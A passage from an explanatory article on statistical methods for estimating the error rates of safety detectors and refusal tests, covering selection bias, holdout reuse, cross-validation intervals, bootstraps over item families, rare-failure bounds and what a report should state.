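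Suppose a team scores ten finished detectors on 500 prompts, and all ten have a true error rate of 12%. Each score has a standard error of 1.45 points, and each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.6. By a normal approximation, the lowest score will average about 10.6%. The upper end of its usual 95% interval will fall below 12% about one time in eight, instead of the intended one time in 40. The detector with the lowest score therefore looks safer than it is, even though each interval is valid on its own.

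One correction is to widen all ten intervals so that each misses the true score only 0.5% of the time. The chance that any of them misses is then at most 5%, however the scores are correlated. This limit also applies to the winner's interval, whichever detector wins. The multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.81, which widens the margin around a score of 10.6% from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The team must count every detector it tried, including those it discarded.

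Alternatively, the team can choose the best detector on nine folds and score it on the tenth, rotating through the folds as in nested cross-validation for tuning. This removes the bias in the score even though no detector is being trained. Comparisons between the ten detectors also need a correction. There are 45 pairs, so if all the detectors were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences on average.

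Choosing a measure can be another form of selection. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 data sets using six common measures, and the winner depended on the measure in 31% of the data sets. A team that picks the measure after seeing the results can make either method look better.

### Using one item set for many versions

Developers often improve a detector in rounds. They score a version on their 500 prompts, study its errors, change something and score it again. After several rounds, the latest version may score higher partly because of changes that help only on those 500 prompts.

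Nested cross-validation cannot correct this bias, because its proof requires the outer fold to be independent of everything that shaped the detector. If a developer adds a feature after reading a missed attack, knowledge of that attack affects every later version, including versions trained without the attack. The outer scores are then as inflated as the inner ones, as they are when random folds separate related prompts.

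As a rough calculation, suppose that in each round the team learns only whether the new version beat the old one, and uses that answer to choose its next change. Ten rounds can then lead to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different final versions. To remain valid for all of them, the interval needs a multiplier of about 4.1 instead of 1.96, which widens the margin for a 10% error rate from 2.6 to about 5.4 percentage points. Developers who see exact scores and read individual errors could arrive at many more versions, and an interval widened to cover them all would be too wide to be useful.

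In 2015, Dwork and colleagues showed that a held-out set becomes less reliable with each decision that depends on it. They also designed a "reusable holdout", which limits what each query reveals so that developers can use the set repeatedly with known accuracy. This method protects a set only if developers have not already seen its items or exact scores.

Roth also points to a new test set that Recht and colleagues built in 2019 for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images. Every model's accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. Roth attributes this to years of reuse, but the drop alone does not prove it, because the new images might have been harder. The invented team would face the same problem if it collected 500 new prompts and its detector's error rate rose from 10% to 14%. To help tell the two explanations apart, the team could score an old version of the detector,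 from before most of the changes, on both sets of prompts. If the old version's error rate rose just as much, the new prompts are probably harder. A much smaller rise would suggest that the later versions had been fitted to the old prompts.

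## Choosing, checking and reporting an interval

Many teams cannot train a model thousands of times, and a team that tests a finished chatbot has no model to train. Both can use intervals that require less computation, but these intervals do not all cover the same error rate. Several start from a score that the evaluator has made more stable by splitting the data many times.

### What repeated splitting buys

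Suppose an evaluator divides the items at random into a training part and a test part, does this J times, and averages the J test scores. Let σ² be the variance of one such score and τ the covariance between two of them. In the form that Eve and colleagues give, the variance of the average is

Var(average score) = σ²/J + τ(J − 1)/J

As the number of splits grows, the first term goes to zero, but the second approaches τ. This floor exists because every split reuses the same finite set of items.

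Nadeau and Bengio's 2003 rule of thumb sets τ equal to σ² times the share of items in the test part. With a 20% test part, even unlimited splitting would then give a score no steadier than one from a single test set five times as large, which is the size of the whole data set. Eve and colleagues measured larger gains on real data. They fine-tuned three language models on 1,000 Yelp reviews to predict star ratings, and trained image classifiers to find cancer in 400 tissue scans. The table shows how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally steady score.

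| Model | Task | Gain, 5 splits | Gain, 20 splits | Nominal 95% interval, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Reviews | 3.7 | 7.4 | 5.2–11.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Reviews | 3.6 | 11.1 | 7.9–16.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reviews | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.3–9.8 |
| DenseNet121 | Tissue scans | 4.7 | 7.8 | 5.7–11.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | Tissue scans | 4.6 | 7.6 | 5.4–12.2 |
| WideResNet101_2 | Tissue scans | 5.3 | 11.1 | 7.9–16.7 |

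The gains can exceed five because models trained on different splits make different mistakes on the same item, and averaging smooths these out. If t is the test share and c is the correlation between two models' losses on items that both left out, the gain is roughly

J / [1 + (J − 1)tc]

With 20 splits and a test share of 20%, this value is 4.2 when the models always agree (c = 1) and 6.9 when c is 0.5. A linear probe hardly changes from one split to the next, so the hypothetical team would gain little over an ordinary 10-fold score. A team that fine-tunes a language model would gain more. An evaluator can estimate c after three splits and stop early if c is high.

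Retraining on one fixed split with new random seeds is a poor substitute for using fresh splits. In a simulation with 100 training items, 20 runs of a small neural network on the same split gave a gain of 2.1, compared with 6.7 for 20 fresh splits.

Repeating the splits makes the score steadier but does not give a valid interval, because the spread of the J scores estimates σ² − τ and the evaluator needs to know τ. Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √J gives a standard error that shrinks towards zero as J grows. For the invented team, 200 splits might have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the formula would give a standard error of 0.3 points, while the true value under the covariances invented earlier is about 2.2. Eve and colleagues could estimate τ only because they repeated the whole procedure on many separately drawn data sets, which a team with one set of prompts cannot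 do.

They compared each test score with the true error rate of the model that produced it, so their gains also leave out the part of the uncertainty that comes from differences in true error rate between models trained on different data.

### Rival intervals

The table compares five alternatives to nested cross-validation. In it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test items, s is the standard deviation of the test losses, and s_J is the standard deviation of the scores from J random splits. For the half-sample method, the evaluator splits the data in half R times, and A_r and B_r are the scores from the two halves of split r.

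| Interval | Standard error | Target | Fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched test set, no refitting | s/√n₂ | Error of the fitted model | 1 | Wide, because few items are left for testing |
| Corrected resampled t | s_J × √(1/J + n₂/n₁) | Average error with n₁ training items | J | Assumes a value for τ |
| Conservative-Z | √[Σ(A_r − B_r)²/(2R)] | Average error with n₁ training items | (2R + 1)J | Tends to be too wide |
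| Bayle and colleagues' interval | √[ē(1 − ē)/n] for 0/1 losses | k-fold test error | K | Leaves out variation between training sets |
| Bootstrap over item families | None; uses percentiles | Error on new families, with the trained models fixed | No extra fits | Too narrow with few families |

An untouched test set gives a direct estimate of the deployed detector's performance, provided that the team deploys the detector exactly as tested. Refitting it on all the items afterwards would produce a different model. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found the interval from such a test set very reliable, because data reuse affects it least, but considerably wider than the corrected t-interval or Bayle and colleagues' interval.

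#### The corrected resampled t-interval

Nadeau and Bengio's corrected interval replaces the unknown τ with their rule of thumb. The expected value of s_J² is σ² − τ, so the variance of the average score is s_J² multiplied, on average, by

1/J + τ/(σ² − τ)

If τ is σ²n₂/(n₁ + n₂), the second term becomes n₂/n₁. The interval then uses a multiplier from the t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

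Suppose the invented team makes 25 random splits into 450 training prompts and 50 test prompts, and the 25 scores have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The standard error is 4.0 × √(1/25 + 50/450), or about 1.6 points. With a multiplier of 2.06, the interval runs from 6.8% to 13.2%. The team needs 25 fits, compared with 11,000 for the nested interval.

The rule of thumb is correct if the losses do not depend on which training set the evaluator drew. The covariances invented for the team do not meet that condition. If the detectors agree on the prompts they both test, the scores from two splits have a correlation of about 0.23 instead of the assumed 0.1. The true standard error is then about 2.3 points, so the corrected interval is still about a third too narrow.

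#### Conservative-Z

Nadeau and Bengio's Conservative-Z interval requires no assumed value for τ. The evaluator divides the items at random into two halves, computes a repeated-splitting score within each half, and squares the difference between the two scores. If the items are independent, the two scores are too, so half the squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the variance of a score from one half. The evaluator averages this estimate over R random divisions and centers the interval on the score from the full data.

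However, this estimate is for scores from 250 prompts, and the team's score uses 500. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, the standard error is about 1.4 times too large, although Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found the intervals only slightly too wide in practice. With 12 divisions and 10 splits per score, the method requires 250 fits.

Roth's "Conservative-Z", described earlier, is a different rule that involves no half-samples.

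#### Bayle and colleagues' interval

For losses of 0 and 1, Bayle and colleagues' main variance estimate is simply ē(1 − ē), so their interval is the usual one with a precise target. A second version averages the variance within each fold. If ē_k is the error rate in fold k, it replaces ē(1 − ē) with

(1/K) Σₖ [m/(m − 1)] ēₖ(1 − ēₖ)

The two gave nearly identical results in their experiments.

#### A bootstrap over item families

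To bootstrap over families, an evaluator with 50 families draws 50 of them with replacement, averages all their losses, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages are the ends of the interval. This works for a finished model as long as there are enough families.

For a trained detector, the bootstrap leaves out the covariance from shared training data if the evaluator only redraws the stored losses. In the invented example with 50 families of ten prompts, this omission would lower the standard error from 2.82 points to 2.24. Retraining the detector on every bootstrap sample would include that covariance, as long as all copies of a family stay in the same fold.

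### Ranking scores

Yousef writes the area under the ROC curve (AUC) as an average over pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt. A pair counts as 1 if the attack scores higher, 0 if it scores lower, and ½ if the two tie.

An outer fold with 25 attacks and 25 harmless prompts contains 625 pairs, and each prompt appears in 25 of them. The pairs are therefore not independent, and there are no item losses from which to compute the s²/m that nested cross-validation subtracts. For this reason, *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) describes the nested method as not directly applicable to the ROC curve or to the c-index, a similar ranking score for survival times, and uses a bootstrap instead. In a test with the c-index, the bootstrap's 95% intervals had coverage close to 95% or somewhat higher.

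*Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) nevertheless adapts nested cross-validation to the c-index. In its example with 100 observations and 150 features, the unadjusted 90% intervals were too narrow. An adaptation is possible because the identity behind the nested method needs only an outer score that equals the model's true score on average. The AUC meets this condition, so the evaluator has to replace only the term s²/m. A standard large-sample formula for the variance of an AUC is

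s_A²/m_A + s_H²/m_H

Here m_A and m_H are the numbers of attacks and harmless prompts in the outer fold. For each attack, the evaluator computes the share of harmless prompts that score below it, and s_A² is the variance of these shares. Likewise, s_H² is the variance of the share of attacks that score above each harmless prompt. The formula is rough for folds this small, so a team that uses it should check the coverage on its own data.

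Ranking scores can be difficult even when the evaluator hasn't trained any models. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested intervals for already trained models on 24 classification and segmentation tasks. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand and depended strongly on the choice of score. Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian intervals as the more flexible option for scores such as F1.

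#### Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate

Safety teams often want to know what share of attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of harmless prompts. With 250 harmless prompts, the threshold depends on the two or three that score highest. If a team sets the threshold just high enough that the detector flags 2 of the 250, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25% to 2.9%, so the detection rate at exactly 1% is uncertain too.

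A simpler approach is to choose the threshold within each training set and report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on the left-out prompts. Both rates are averages of losses of 0 and 1, so the nested procedure works for each if every fold has the same number of attacks. The false-alarm rate will not be exactly 1%, but readers can see what it was.

Harmless prompts are usually much easier to collect than attacks. Using 10,000 independent harmless prompts to set the threshold narrows the plausible range for the true false-alarm rate to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

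### Rare failures

Both the usual and the nested standard error are zero when a system makes no errors, but an exact bound is still available if the items are independent. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

No failures in 500 items rules out failure rates above about 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 independent items without a failure. A single failure in n items raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n.

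The usual interval is still poor when there are only a few failures. For 2 failures in 500 items, it runs from −0.2% to 1.0%, while the exact Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.05% to 1.4%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval is easy to compute. If all failure rates are equally plausible beforehand, its ends after f failures in n items are quantiles of the Beta(1 + f, 1 + n − f) distribution.

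None of these formulas accounts for shared training data or related items. In Kaur's example, related items raised the upper bound about tenfold.

### An order of decisions

A team can find a suitable interval by answering five questions in order.

1. **Does the team train anything on the items?** Weights, thresholds and a fitted judge all count. If the answer is no, the team needs no folds and can skip the fourth question.
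2. **Are the items related?** If they are, the team should treat the family as the unit throughout. For a finished model with unrelated items, the Wilson interval is enough.
3. **How many independent families are there?** With 50 or more, clustered standard errors or a family bootstrap should work reasonably well for a finished model. With a few dozen, a Bayesian model of the families is safer. With fewer than about ten, any interval rests mostly on assumptions, so the team should show the result for each family.
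4. **Can the team afford the fits?** If it can, nested cross-validation with whole families in each fold is the best match for the error of the fitted model. If not, the corrected resampled t-interval needs only about 25 fits.
5. **Can the team collect a fresh test set?** If it can, it should consider doing so even when it can afford the nested interval.

The cutoffs in the third question are rough judgements, because the right numbers depend on how unequal the families are and how rare failures are.

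A fresh test set can be small. The invented team's nested interval had a margin of 4.3 points, and about 190 new, unrelated prompts would give the same margin for a 10% error rate. That interval would apply to the detector trained on all 500 original prompts. It would be valid whether or not the training method is stable, as long as the team kept the new prompts out of development. For many teams, labelling 190 prompts is less work than implementing nested cross-validation correctly.

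#### The detector

Suppose the team's 500 prompts are 50 requests, each worded ten ways, and the detector is a linear probe trained on those prompts. The ten wordings of a request are related, so the prompts form 50 families. The 11,000 fits take about nine minutes, so the team can use the nested procedure, keeping each family in a single fold and computing the variances by family.

If the detector is a fine-tuned language model that takes ten minutes to train, 25 fits take a little over four hours. The team could hold out five whole families in each fit and compute a corrected resampled t-interval. A fine-tuned model may vary between training sets more than the correction assumes, so the team should treat the result as provisional and collect a fresh test set before deployment.

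#### The refusal test

The invented refusal test has 1,000 items from 50 templates, and the finished chatbot fails on 20% of the items. The team trains nothing, so the only remaining problem is that items share templates. The clustered standard error is 3.27 points. With 50 templates, a t multiplier of 2.01 is slightly better than 1.96 and gives an interval from 13.4% to 26.6%. If the team can label more items, it should write new templates for them.

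### Checking coverage on one's own material

A team with access to a large labelled pool can test an interval before relying on it. Suppose the pool has 6,000 prompts in 600 families of ten, and the team wants to know how its intervals behave with 50 families. It can proceed as follows:

1. Draw 50 whole families at random.
2. Compute each candidate interval from those 500 prompts.
3. Train the detector on all 500 and measure its error rate on the other 5,500. This is the reference value.
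4. Record whether each interval contains the reference value, and if not, on which side it missed.
5. Repeat with new draws, perhaps 500 times.

Bayle and colleagues tested their intervals in much the same way, by drawing 500 training sets from a large real data set. Their target was the k-fold test error, so they used the average error rate of the models from the folds as the reference value. A team that checks other intervals also needs a reference value that matches the target of those intervals.

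As in Roth's study, the reference value has an error of its own. If q is the reference value's standard error divided by the interval's correct standard error, a perfect 95% interval should contain the reference value with probability

2Φ(1.96/√(1 + q²)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.2 within families give the reference value a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the correct standard error for the interval is 2.8 points, the team should expect 94.3% coverage instead of 95%. With a pool of only 1,000 prompts, 500 would be left for the reference value, and the expected coverage would be about 87%.

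The reference value must be computed from prompts that are not in the sample used for the interval. Eve and colleagues checked the intervals for their own gains and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value in 216 of 240 cases, or 90%. Each small sample was also part of the reference, and they note that this made the coverage look slightly too good. Of the 24 misses, 20 were on the same side, a sign that the estimates were biased as well as noisy.

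Coverage also has to be considered together with width. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues divided the median width of each method's 95% intervals by the standard deviation of its scores over repeated samples. This ratio should be about 4 for a well-calibrated interval, and they rejected methods with ratios above 8 because their intervals were too wide to be useful.

High coverage can be a warning sign. André and colleagues explain that if every sample gives the same score, every interval shrinks to a single point that appears to match the truth, so measured coverage is 100%. This could happen with a pool in which the system never fails.

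With 500 draws, chance alone moves the measured coverage by about ±2 points. The draws also overlap, since 600 families contain only 12 separate samples of 50. The result therefore describes this pool better than it describes other material. To avoid overlap, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues generated 5.1 million rows for most of their data sets.

The computing time is manageable for a probe. With 25 repetitions of the nested procedure and 0.05 seconds per fit, 500 draws take about nine and a half hours. The larger obstacle is that a team with only 500 labelled prompts has no pool to draw from. It can use a public one, but the check is informative only if that pool has a similar error rate and similar families, and if the team trains the same kind of detector on it.

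### What a report should state

The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval, according to André and colleagues. An interval is of limited use, however, if readers cannot tell what it covers. A report on a safety classifier or refusal test should state:

- the number of errors and the number of items, as well as the percentage
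- the error rate that the interval is meant to cover, and the kinds of prompts it applies to
- what counts as an item family, how many there are, and how large the biggest one is
- everything the team fitted or chose using the items, and how many versions it tried
- the method, the nominal coverage, the software, and the numbers of folds and repetitions
- for a nested interval, whether the standard error came from the estimate or from one of the procedure's limits
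- who or what judged the responses, and how often a second judge agreed

If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the team can usually still release each item's loss with an anonymous family label. Other evaluators could then compute clustered standard errors and paired comparisons.

For the invented probe, suppose that the nested procedure with whole families gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The team might then write:

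> The probe made 50 errors on 500 prompts (10%). The 95% confidence interval for the deployed probe's error rate on new requests from the same sources is 4.5% to 15.5%. The prompts are 50 requests, each worded ten ways, and all wordings of a request were in the same fold. The interval comes from nested cross-validation with ten folds and 200 repetitions, and neither limit on the standard error applied. We chose the layer and threshold beforehand, using other prompts. Two people labelled every prompt and agreed on 96% of them. We have not tested the probe on attack methods missing from these data.
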